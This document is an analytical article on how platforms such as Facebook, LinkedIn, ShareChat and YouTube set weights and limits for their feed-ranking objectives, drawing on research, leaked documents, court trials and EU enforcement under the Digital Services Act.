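LinkedIn's stakeholders didn't want a menu of trade-offs to choose from, while Pinterest built its system around one. A likely reason is that the decision at LinkedIn pitted teams with different responsibilities against each other, whereas Pinterest was balancing two kinds of engagement on one feed. A menu helps people choose when they broadly agree on their goals, but otherwise it gives them more to argue about.

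### Learning preferences from comparisons

People who can't state an exchange rate between outcomes may still know which of two results they prefer. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) uses such choices to estimate a decision-maker's *utility*, a single number for how good a set of outcomes is.

Suppose a manager trades off comments against time spent at a constant rate. If the manager prefers a result with 3% more comments and 1% less time spent to one with 1% more comments and no change in time spent, then 1% of time spent is worth less than 2% of comments to them. If they then prefer 2% more comments with no change in time spent to the first result, 1% of time spent is worth more than 1% of comments, so the exchange rate is between 1 and 2.

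Lin and colleagues model utility with a Gaussian process, so the rate of trade-off between outcomes doesn't have to be constant. Utility can fall slowly at first and then sharply once time spent is down by more than 1%, or it can peak at a middle value. They use a second Gaussian process to predict the outcomes of untested policies, and search for policies whose predicted outcomes have high utility.

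People make mistakes, especially when two options are close. If g(y) is the utility of result y, the model gives the probability of choosing y₁ over y₂ as

Φ((g(y₁) − g(y₂)) / (√2 λ)),

where λ measures how erratic the answers are. If the utilities differ by λ, the person picks the better result about 76% of the time. If they differ by 2λ, the figure is 92%.

The software chooses pairs whose better option has the highest expected utility, E[max(g(y₁), g(y₂))]. If two results each have an expected utility of 1, with independent standard deviations of 0.5, the better of the two has an expected utility of about 1.28. For two results with an expected utility of 0.2 and the same uncertainty, the figure is about 0.48. The software therefore asks the manager about promising results whose value is uncertain, and avoids bad results and those that no policy is likely to achieve. Lin and colleagues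 prove that if the manager answers without error and the achievable results are known, no other question adds more to the expected utility of the best result the software can then recommend.

In five pilots at Meta, data scientists and engineers who regularly tuned ranking policies compared pairs of results with four to nine outcomes. They took 8 to 13 seconds on average for each pair. At that speed, 75 comparisons take about 15 minutes, far less than one round of live tests. About 10% of their answers were errors.

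The evidence that Lin and colleagues' method finds better policies comes from simulations of problems such as car design, in which the decision-makers chose the worse option 10% of the time. The method found better designs than searches that mapped the whole frontier or asked only about results already measured. Only a search that knew the true utility did better. Asking all 75 questions after the first batch worked about as well as spreading them over three rounds, so a manager would need to attend only one session.

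Those simulations made errors equally likely for every pair. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) argues that this is too simple, because people's errors often depend on how far apart the options are. A larger problem is deciding whose preferences to learn. The managers of a video team and a messaging team might answer the same questions differently, and averaging their answers would hide a disagreement that the company ought to settle. A preference inferred from 75 answers is also harder for outsiders to check than a stated limit.

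### One long-term metric

A company could avoid negotiating trade-offs by choosing the weights that best serve a long-term goal. If that goal were retention, a change that increased comments but reduced time spent would be worthwhile only if it brought people back more often. Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, took this approach at ShareChat, an Indian social media company. They call the goal a "North Star" and give long-term retention and growth as examples.

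The ranking formula combined predictions of nine behaviours, such as likes, shares and ending the session. Over three weeks, the team randomly varied the weights for 4.5 million users. It then estimated how other weights would have performed by giving more importance to users whose random weights were similar:

estimated reward = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = p_new(aᵢ) / p_random(aᵢ).

Here aᵢ is the set of weights that user i received and rᵢ is the measured reward, such as whether the user returned. The ratio wᵢ is how likely those weights are under the new policy divided by how likely they were in the random draw. A user with a ratio of 3 counts three times as much as a user with a ratio of 1.

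A few users with very large ratios can make a bad policy look good, so Jeunen and colleagues maximised a cautious lower estimate of the reward. They also advise against drawing weights uniformly from a range, as Pinterest did with its two weights. With eight weights drawn this way, only about 17% of draws have every weight within the middle 80% of its range, so few users receive settings close to the current ones. A bell-shaped distribution centred on the current weights avoids much of this problem.

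Even with 4.5 million users, retention was too noisy to optimise. The confidence intervals for its improvement extended to 300%, a gain that no ranking change could plausibly achieve. The team instead maximised a proxy that it had built from past A/B tests to detect changes in the North Star metric with less data.

It then tested the new weights for two weeks on two short-video platforms, with separate weights for each type of feed on platform B. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the changes from the existing weights:

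| Outcome | Platform A, 6.4 million users | Platform B, 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |
| Users returning the next day | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time on the platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Heavy users | +0.07% to +0.30% | −0.07% to +0.51% |

The proxy improved in both tests, but next-day return clearly improved only on platform B. Next-day return is a short-term measure of retention, so the results don't show whether more people were still using either platform months later.

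The approach gives every trade-off the same justification, and people can test that justification against what users later do. But anything that doesn't affect the chosen metric gets no weight. If a policy takes attention from small creators and users return just as often, the creators' loss doesn't count against the policy. A company that cares about that loss for its own sake would have to add a constraint, which again means setting a limit.

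### Constraints that nobody wrote down

Feng and colleagues say that first-time users of Meta's tuning system often leave out a necessary constraint. In their example, an engineer who wants better video quality might maximise the quality of uploads but forget to limit the number that fail. The search then makes every phone upload at high quality, even over a poor connection, and more uploads fail.

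A person tuning by hand would probably notice the failures and stop, but an automated search keeps going because failed uploads don't affect its score. Feng and colleagues report that teaching sessions, office hours, direct collaboration and better interfaces for comparing several objectives have helped, though they don't say how often users still make the mistake.

The opposite mistake is to choose an outcome too distant from the change. For example, an engineer adjusting how a phone app stores temporary files might try to maximise daily users. The adjustment's effect on daily users is too small to measure easily, but it directly affects memory use and the number of files the app has to fetch again.

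People are less likely to catch a missing constraint when a search runs faster. When each short test at Meta lasts a few days, people often review the trade-offs and objectives before approving the next batch. When tests last only hours, the software runs every round without human review. A team using the faster design should spend more time listing constraints beforehand, or have the software monitor many more outcomes and stop if any of them moves unexpectedly.

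### Leaving the final choice to people

Most of these systems leave the final decision to a person. In Lin and colleagues' method, the decision-maker sees the results of every policy tested and picks one, though the software may sort the list using its estimate of the decision-maker's utility. LinkedIn reviewed its live results before extending the new allowances to all jobs, and at Pinterest someone has to choose α.

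This makes sense because a manager may know that another team is about to launch a conflicting change, or may see a drop in an outcome that nobody thought to constrain.

People who choose a policy after seeing the results can be misled by luck. If ten policies have the same true effect, the one with the best measurement will on average look about 1.5 standard errors better than it is, so managers should compare the Gaussian process's estimates instead of the raw results. People can also loosen a limit when an attractive policy breaks it, which is sometimes right because the original limit may have been a guess. A team can allow exceptions and still keep its limits meaningful if it writes the limits down before the test and records who approved each exception and why. Repeated exceptions to a limit would suggest that it doesn't reflect what the company wants.

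### Limits set by law

Some limits are legal requirements that companies can't waive. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems. Very large platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their systems create, and offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Computer Weekly's *European Commission TikToks addictive design breaches EU law* notes that the assessment must cover harm to children's mental health.

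In January 2025, the European Commission, which enforces the Act on very large platforms, ordered X to hand over internal documents about its recommender and to preserve records of future changes. That December, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act, over account verification, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not ranking.

Enforcement focused more directly on feeds in 2026. In February, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) listed a "highly personalised recommender system" among the features whose risks TikTok had failed to assess adequately. TikTok called the findings "categorically false", according to Daher's *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings* (2026). In July, MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reported a similar finding against Instagram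 and Facebook. In November, the Commission issued a separate preliminary finding about TikTok's "rabbit holes", in which the feed shows users more videos on subjects such as weight loss after they watch or like some. TikTok disputes this finding too, which could lead to a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026).

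The Act sets no numerical limit, such as a maximum share of videos about dieting. To meet its duty to reduce risk, a company has to decide which outcomes to limit and at what level, and an average over all users is a poor choice. Suppose a new policy raises the share of dieting videos from 20% to 40% for the most vulnerable 1% of users and changes nothing for anyone else. The average share rises by only 0.2 percentage points, which would satisfy a limit of half a point. To catch this harm, the team would need a separate constraint for the vulnerable group, or one on the number of users whose feeds exceed a set share of dieting videos. Both measures are noisier than an average over all users, so they need larger tests.

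## What internal documents and user surveys show about the limits chosen

Companies rarely publish the limits they set on their feeds, and European law lets them choose the numbers. Most of what outsiders know comes from documents that employees leaked or courts released. The fullest record covers Facebook's News Feed between 2017 and 2021. Surveys record what users think of the results.

### Points for a meaningful interaction

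In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the feed would favour posts from friends, family and groups over posts from businesses, brands and media. In a post quoted by Nieman Lab (2018), he wrote that watching video or reading news was too often "just a passive experience". Mosseri (2018), who ran News Feed at the time, wrote in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* that the plan was to make the feed "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation". Zuckerberg told users he expected them to spend less time on Facebook, so the company publicly accepted a loss in one outcome.

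Staff had another reason for the change, Facebook's fear that people would eventually leave. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people were posting less about their own lives, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report that draws on leaked documents.

The company's answer was a metric called *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI, which adds up points for what people do with a post:

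| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then raised or lowered the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook ranked the feed to maximize MSI, so the point values affected both the ranking and the measure of success.

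Before multipliers, a like earned one point and a long comment earned 30, so four long comments counted for more than 100 likes. Hostile comments earned as many points as kind ones. In 2018 a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are "guilty of saying" drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. If each share and comment counted for 30 points, the post earned 870,000 points from them.

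MSI did well on the outcomes Facebook was watching. In tests in August 2018, time spent fell as predicted, comments declined more slowly than before, and the number of daily users mostly improved. KEYT describes an internal note from November 2019 that also said the metric had quickly helped engagement. One memo said users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

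### Side effects that the tests missed

In the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought the quality of their feeds had declined. Researchers also wrote that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares", which the formula rewarded heavily.

Publishers and political parties changed what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80% because of the new ranking. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

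An experiment that randomizes viewers can't detect whether a ranking change leads political parties to post angrier content, because both arms see the same angrier posts. Facebook learned about this effect by talking to the parties, which is weaker evidence than an experiment because a party has reason to blame an algorithm for its own tone. BuzzFeed's chief executive also complained to Facebook that the ranking rewarded divisive material, but BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018 and so may have had its own reason to blame the ranking.

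Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats over 15 months on Facebook pages about Spanish politics. But that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the ranking changed, so the rise may have had little to do with Facebook. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This is a fair answer to anyone who blames MSI for national polarisation, but it doesn't address the parties' narrower complaint that the formula rewarded attacks. MSI had no term for what people chose to post, and such omissions are the danger described by the theorem on incomplete objectives.

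### The weight on anger

Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, a Washington Post report on internal documents, trace how the weights on emoji reactions changed relative to a like:

| Date | "Angry" | "Love" and "sad" |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

By 2019 Facebook's data scientists had found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. Staff proposed lower weights for several emoji that July, but the company dropped a worldwide version of the plan at the last minute. One employee later wrote that the company had chosen caution because it preferred not to distinguish between emotions.

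When Facebook finally cut the weight on the anger reaction to zero, people saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. According to one document, they were as active on Facebook as before.

That is plausible because people clicked "angry" far less often than "like". In 2020 they clicked "angry" about 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times. At a weight of 1.5, all the angry reactions counted for about 1% as much as the likes, so removing them from the ranking would barely alter most people's feeds and would matter mainly for the few posts that drew a lot of anger. But the Post doesn't report the test's length or margin of error, and Facebook raised the weights on "love" and "sad" at the same time.

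Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticises the Post for framing the story around anger when the fivefold weight applied to all five new emoji. Facebook hadn't chosen to reward anger in particular, but it kept the same weight for all five signals for about a year after its own staff found that they meant different things.

Other weights were much larger. A live video could count up to 600 times as much as other posts until Facebook capped the multiplier at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. A comment with only a full stop counted as much as 15 likes until the company stopped counting such comments in 2020.

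Facebook's rule for demoting posts it considered harmful failed because scores had no upper limit. The rule could halve a post's score. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put a post at the top of a feed. The rule controlled only the change in score. A limit on a measured outcome, such as how many people saw demoted posts, would have revealed the problem quickly.

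### A safety change that cost sessions

In 2020 Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, New York Times, 2020) reports that posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated "bad for the world". *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* quotes an internal analysis that found this pattern especially among the top 1–2% of posts by reach.

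The team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, then ran two experiments on the feed:

1. A strong demotion made objectionable posts less visible, but people opened Facebook less often.
2. A milder demotion of a larger set of posts left more objectionable content in feeds, but didn't reduce sessions or time spent.

Facebook approved the milder version. An internal summary called the results of the first experiment good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions".

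In effect, the team was minimising exposure to bad posts under the constraint that sessions must not fall. The Times gives no effect sizes, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much protection it gave up to keep sessions from falling. In an invented example, suppose the strong version cut views of bad posts by 10% and sessions by 0.2%, while the mild one cut views by 4% and left sessions unchanged. By choosing the mild version, Facebook would have given up a further six-point cut in views of bad posts to avoid losing 0.2% of sessions. At that rate, it would have valued avoiding a 1% loss of sessions at least as much as a 30-point cut in those views.

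A rule against any detectable fall also becomes stricter as tests include more users, so at Meta's scale a safety change could fail because of a loss too small for a smaller platform to detect. A stated limit of, say, 0.1% would avoid this problem and make someone take responsibility for the number.

The loss might have been temporary too, just as Facebook's early gain from removing quality terms later turned into a loss. Arguments that a loss is temporary often fail inside a company. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years, explained in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that it is hard to convince people that something bad for their current metrics will be good in two years.

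Facebook disputed that usage decided such cases. A spokesman, Joe Osborne, told the Times that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the employees who had talked to reporters had no decision-making authority. The summary of the "bad for the world" tests is harder to dismiss than the employees' accounts, because the team wrote it for colleagues and described its own reason for trying a different approach. Osborne's statement doesn't contradict the summary, which mentions sessions, not time spent.

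After the 2020 US election, Facebook temporarily gave more weight to its quality scores for news publishers. Mainstream outlets became more visible, and partisan pages became less visible. Some employees asked to keep the change, but Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, said the company had never planned to make it permanent.

### What counted as a material loss

Zuckerberg faced a similar choice in April 2020. Facebook's ranking used a boost called downstream MSI to favor posts that people were likely to comment on or share as the posts passed along a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing the boost on civic and health posts helped limit false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other subjects.

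Stepanov wrote to colleagues after the meeting that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Her account contains no number, so a team reading it couldn't tell whether a loss of 0.1%, or of 1%, was acceptable.

The limits show that Facebook put MSI ahead of reducing false content, because it limited how far MSI could fall, if only vaguely, but set no limit on false content. If it had instead capped the share of views going to false content and maximised MSI within that cap, the only acceptable policy could have been one that lowered MSI slightly. The same test results can lead to opposite decisions, depending on which outcome has the limit.

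Facebook later accepted a larger trade-off for political content. In 2021 it removed all the weight on predicted comments and shares for civic posts, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. Two other platforms at the workshop behind that paper said they also modified their ranking for civic and health content. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, told the Journal that for sensitive subjects the downsides of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits. User surveys had helped prompt Facebook's change. The public record doesn't include the change's effect on MSI.

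### Documents from the 2026 trials

Lawsuits over harm to young users have since brought more documents to light. The Markup's *‘We’re basically pushers’* (2026) follows cases in federal and state court in California. According to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*, a group of US states opened their case against Meta in Oakland in August 2026, the first trial in litigation covering 3,000 claims. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?* that the damages could reach $1 trillion.

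The reported exhibits mostly concern company goals, not ranking weights. A 2016 email described "teen time spent" as Instagram's overall goal. At an earlier trial in Los Angeles, a lawyer showed Zuckerberg documents with goals for increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, where the minimum age is 13. Zuckerberg said he didn't remember the context of an email more than ten years old, according to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026). Roya News' *Documents Reveal Instagram Monitored Minors’ Activity* (2026) describes average daily use rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. The article appeared in early March, so the 2026 figure may be a target.

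Meta denies that it ranks posts this way. At a separate trial in Tennessee, Tessa Lyons, Instagram's vice president of product, said, "Our algorithm is not tuned to maximize time spent" (MLex, 2026). She said that Instagram's adverts would make less money if it were.

Her statement and the 2016 email can both be true, partly because ten years separate them and partly because a company can pursue an outcome at different levels. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* lists four: company-wide goals, team goals measured against a holdout over 6 to 12 months, launch criteria in tests of one or two weeks, and terms in the ranking formula. A team can leave time spent out of the formula and still launch only the weights that increase it. A court would need the launch criteria and the results of individual tests to find out whether Instagram did this.

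The choice of measure can also make a safety feature look better than it is. When Instagram launched Take a Break, a reminder to close the app, Mosseri wrote that over 90% of the teenagers who turned it on in early tests had kept it on. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports that he acknowledged in court that the share of teenagers using it was in the low single digits before Instagram made it the default. If 3% of teenagers turn a feature on and 90% of them keep it on, only 2.7% of teenagers still use it. Mosseri argued in defence that most teenagers didn't want the feature and Instagram went ahead anyway, which is some evidence that low demand doesn't always stop a safety change.

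Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, testified that he had seen internal surveys asking users, including teenagers, about harmful content and the negative feelings it caused, according to Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). Meta therefore had data on some of these outcomes, but it may not have studied others. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports on unredacted filings that describe Meta rebuffing internal efforts to study the effects of social media on teenagers' health.

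Lawyers choose exhibits to win a case, and the leaked files also passed through people who thought the company was doing harm. The most quoted line from the trial documents, "IG is a drug… we're basically pushers", comes from a chat between researchers and is evidence of their opinion rather than an experimental result. Egypt Independent reports that the companies say the released documents give a misleading picture of their platforms and safety work. Meta has the complete record of its tests and could publish the ones that support its view.

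Some leaked results favour ranking. In February 2018, a researcher almost completely turned off the ranking algorithm for 0.05% of Facebook's users. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) reports that their experience got worse, although Facebook made more money. In a published experiment from 2020, a chronological feed raised the share of views going to untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The ranked feeds in that experiment included quality terms as well as engagement, so the result supports limiting engagement ranking rather than abolishing it.

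### Asking whether a video matches your interests

Surveys can measure some of what clicks don't. In January 2026, Meta described how it uses them to rank Reels, Facebook's short videos. Each day it asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video they have just watched matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. It converts the answers to yes or no and trains a small model to predict them, mostly from the main ranking model's existing predictions. Meta then adds the predicted answer to the value model as another term, which modestly boosts videos with high scores and demotes those with low ones.

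The new model predicted the answers better than Meta's earlier rules of thumb:

| Measure | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all predictions that were right) | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision (share of predicted matches that were real) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall (share of real matches it found) | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Meta then ran A/B tests with over 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2% and violations of content rules fell by 0.34%. Retention also improved, but Meta gives no figure for it and reports no margins of error or test lengths for any of these results.

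On these numbers, Meta improved ratings without giving up engagement, whereas the "bad for the world" model reduced sessions. The difference is probably due to what the surveys asked. People tend to keep watching videos that match their interests, but they may also keep watching posts they consider bad for the world. A company that surveys users only about their interests will therefore find few conflicts with engagement, even if its feed is full of posts that those users think do harm.

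Few people answer surveys, and those who do may differ from the rest. Meta weights the responses to correct for this. If occasional viewers make up half the audience but only a fifth of the responses, each of their answers counts 2.5 times and each answer from a frequent viewer counts 0.625 times. This restores the balance between the two groups, but it can't correct the bias that arises when annoyed viewers skip the survey and contented viewers with the same habits answer it. Meta lists bias in survey sampling among the problems it still has to reduce.

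*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) calls questionnaire answers sparse but high-quality, because they directly reflect "true satisfaction". Partnership on AI's workshop report *Beyond Engagement* warns that too many surveys make people stop answering, which leaves less data for the models. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, platforms also worry about inconsistent answers and annoying users, and often use surveys to gauge general opinion without using them in ranking.

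Predicting one person's survey answer is particularly hard. One platform reported that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with the actual responses, so they explained only about 4% of the variation. These errors partly cancel out in an average over millions of users. A survey average could therefore serve as a constrained outcome in an A/B test even where the individual predictions are too inaccurate to justify a large ranking weight.

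### What Twitter users said they wanted

Users may also rate a feed favorably overall but dislike part of it. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order, outside their usual feed, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

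The table gives the differences between the ranked and the chronological tweets, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author, all subjects | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, politics only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
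| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |

All six differences are statistically significant, but the differences in what people wanted are small. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the ranked feed would be rated higher than a random one from the chronological feed about 52% of the time, or about 45% of the time for political tweets. Twitter's internal tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform.

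This ranking would have satisfied a constraint on average user preference, since the average rose slightly. A team would have needed a separate limit for political tweets to catch the problem, just as it would need one for a vulnerable group of users.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person said they most wanted, breaking ties at random. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without giving readers more from their own side. Many tweets had tied ratings, so the rule could reduce hostility without overriding any stated preference. Users who are free to choose may well build a feed that satisfies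 them but harms an outcome that matters to other people.

The participants came from an online work site and had to install a browser extension. They were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. Each person's third feed drew on only about 20 tweets, half of them from Twitter's ranking, whereas a platform can choose from thousands. The opinions were immediate reactions to single tweets. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram that changed whole feeds for up to three months found no significant effect on how people felt about the other side.

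### A feed that responds to volunteers

All these surveys ask about single posts, so they miss effects that build up over weeks. WIRED's *A Unique Experiment That Could Make Social Media Better*, an essay by researchers who worked with Meta, describes a study designed to measure such effects on Facebook. It has three steps:

1. For three months, repeatedly ask paid volunteers about good experiences on the feed, such as getting useful advice or spending time with friends.
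2. Model how their answers over time depend on the sources and topics they saw.
3. Run the experiment again, choosing the posts that the model predicts will lead to the best answers.

The questions are adapted from an existing scale of online social support. The researchers want to show that any survey measure could be used to steer a feed, which would let a team use people's own reports over several months as an objective or a constraint. They don't argue that platforms should adopt these particular questions.

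The study may have trouble detecting an effect. Workshop participants from several platforms agreed that ranking changes can affect how often people report experiences such as harassment, but seldom affect satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to measure. Paying volunteers should produce more answers per person, but from a smaller and less typical sample.

The research team negotiated a contract that lets Meta delay or change the publication only for legitimate privacy or confidentiality reasons. If the project stops early, the contract allows the researchers to say why. They hadn't yet run the experiment when the essay appeared, and no results seem to have come out since.

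## Keeping metrics within their limits after launch

A policy that satisfies every limit at launch can break one a month later, even if nobody changes its weights. The weights multiply predictions, and the models that make those predictions keep changing. For this reason, LinkedIn had to retune its click weight after almost every new ranking model.

The launch also changes the models' predictions. Before it, the models learn mainly from people on the baseline; once they learn from people on the new weights, their predictions can shift in ways the test didn't show. A team could train a separate model for each arm on that arm's data, but Sigerson and colleagues warn that this may create new differences between the test and the launch, presumably because a model trained on one small arm predicts less well.

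Content and audiences change too. An election increases the number of political posts in feeds, so a policy that kept them below a limit before the campaign may not do so during it. Growth in the share of new users can also push a metric past its limit. Suppose a policy lowers time spent by 0.5% among established users and by 3% among new users. If new users account for 10% of time spent, the overall drop is 0.75%, which is within a limit of 1%. If their share grows to 30%, the drop becomes 1.25%, which exceeds the limit.

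The team may not notice if the new policy pushes a metric past its limit, because once everyone has the policy, no baseline group remains for comparison. If time spent drops in July, the cause could be the policy or the summer holidays.

### How YouTube recalculates its weights

YouTube corrects some of this drift automatically. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, describe a system called Automated Constraint Targeting, which sets a minimum for each secondary metric and looks for the smallest change to the ranking that meets all of them:

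minimise w₁² + … + wₙ², subject to Sᵢ(w) ≥ εᵢ for every i.

Each wᵢ is a weight in the ranking formula that can raise secondary metric Sᵢ, and εᵢ is that metric's limit. If every weight is zero, the original ranking stays as it is. The system works in five steps:

1. For a small fraction of requests, pick two random videos from the candidates and show them in prominent positions.
2. Score both videos using the current models and a trial set of weights. The video with the higher score wins the pair.
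3. Average the metric over all the winners. For likes, this is the share of winning videos that viewers liked.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a grid of trial weights, and keep the smallest weights that satisfy the limits.
5. Put those weights into the live formula, and repeat the whole process regularly, for example every day.

The pairs are random because ordinary records mostly cover videos that the current policy favours, so they contain little about those that other weights would favour. Showing two random videos also degrades the page less than shuffling the whole list.

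In this invented example, the limit requires at least half of the winners to be less than a week old. Each pair contains a new video and an older one, and the formula adds w to the new video's score.

| Pair | New video's score | Older video's score | New video wins if | After retraining, it wins if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Always | Always |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.40 | w is above 0.04 | w is above 0.09 |
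| 3 | 0.30 | 0.42 | w is above 0.12 | w is above 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.45 | w is above 0.25 | w is above 0.30 |

If the system tries weights in steps of 0.05, it starts with a weight of 0.05, at which new videos win two of the four pairs. Retraining then lowers every new video's score by 0.05, so new videos win only one pair at that weight. The next calculation raises the weight to 0.10, and new videos win two pairs again.

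Ten trial values for each of six weights would make a million combinations. To reduce that number, the system can divide the weights into small groups and search one group at a time. Three groups of two need only 300 trials. On YouTube each weight is its own group, because the metrics are only weakly correlated. The algorithm checks only the limits of the group it is adjusting, so a later weight could push an earlier metric back below its limit. When the team reversed the order in which it tuned the weights for two metrics, the weight for one of them was the same, which suggests that those two hardly interfere with each other.

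The smallest weights keep the ranking close to the original, but they don't necessarily reduce the primary metric the least, since a small weight on one term can reduce it more than a large weight on another.

YouTube also calculates the weights separately for each arm of an A/B test, which makes the arms easier to compare. Suppose a new model raises the primary metric by 0.5% but lowers a secondary one by 3%. Some of that gain may be possible only because the secondary metric fell. If the gain shrinks to 0.2% once both arms meet the same limit on the secondary metric, the new model is a smaller improvement than it first appeared.

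### How well the correction worked

To test ACT, the team altered a model in a way known to lower a secondary metric, then ran it live with a fixed weight and with ACT. The metric, which Chang and colleagues describe only as a video property, fell by 13.40% with the fixed weight and by 2.25% with ACT. ACT thus prevented about five-sixths of the fall, but the remaining drop was nearly three times the 0.8% by which routine retraining typically moves this metric, and it would have exceeded a limit of 1% or 2%.

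A second metric affects how different video formats rank. Chang and colleagues say the altered model also lowers this metric, but their table shows it rising by 0.39% with the fixed weight and by 0.03% with ACT. The 0.03% rise is too small to distinguish from zero. If the printed signs are right, ACT probably used a smaller weight than the engineers did, which fits its rule of adding only as much weight as the limit requires.

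Across 100 past A/B tests, the offline estimate for the first metric had a correlation of 0.82 with the live change, so it explained about two-thirds of the variation. That is accurate enough to correct a large fall. But estimates that correlate strongly with live changes can still be too large or too small, as Pinterest's tests also showed. Such errors may explain why ACT's correction was only partial.

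Chang and colleagues don't say whether the correction lowered the primary metric, or by how much. Any loss could also grow unnoticed if retraining makes the limit harder to meet. A team could watch the weights, since a steadily rising weight suggests that meeting a limit is lowering the primary metric by a growing amount.

ACT covers only metrics that a team can calculate for each video, such as likes. It can't keep days active or creators' posting within limits, because neither can be calculated that way. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier YouTube system that directly maximises long-term user satisfaction and includes an algorithm to keep the trade-offs between objectives stable.

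### Testing a guardrail metric before launch

A guardrail metric is an outcome that a team monitors to make sure it doesn't get worse. Schultzberg's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, a Spotify guide, describes two ways to test one. A policy passes an *inferiority test* unless the test finds harm. A *non-inferiority test* requires evidence that any harm is smaller than a margin the team sets beforehand.

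The difference depends on how precise the test is. In each row below, measured time spent fell by 0.3%, and the margin is 1%. Roughly speaking, the true change has a 5% chance of lying beyond each bound.

| Standard error (points) | Lower bound | Upper bound | Evidence of harm? | Evidence that the loss is below 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.12% | +0.52% | No | No |
| 0.25 | −0.71% | +0.11% | No | Yes |
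| 0.10 | −0.46% | −0.14% | Yes | Yes |

An inferiority test is easiest to pass when the experiment is small. A policy that truly lowers time spent by 1% would pass 36% of the time in an experiment with a standard error of 0.5 points, and 74% of the time in a smaller experiment with a standard error of 1 point. It would pass a non-inferiority test with a 1% margin only 5% of the time, regardless of the experiment's size.

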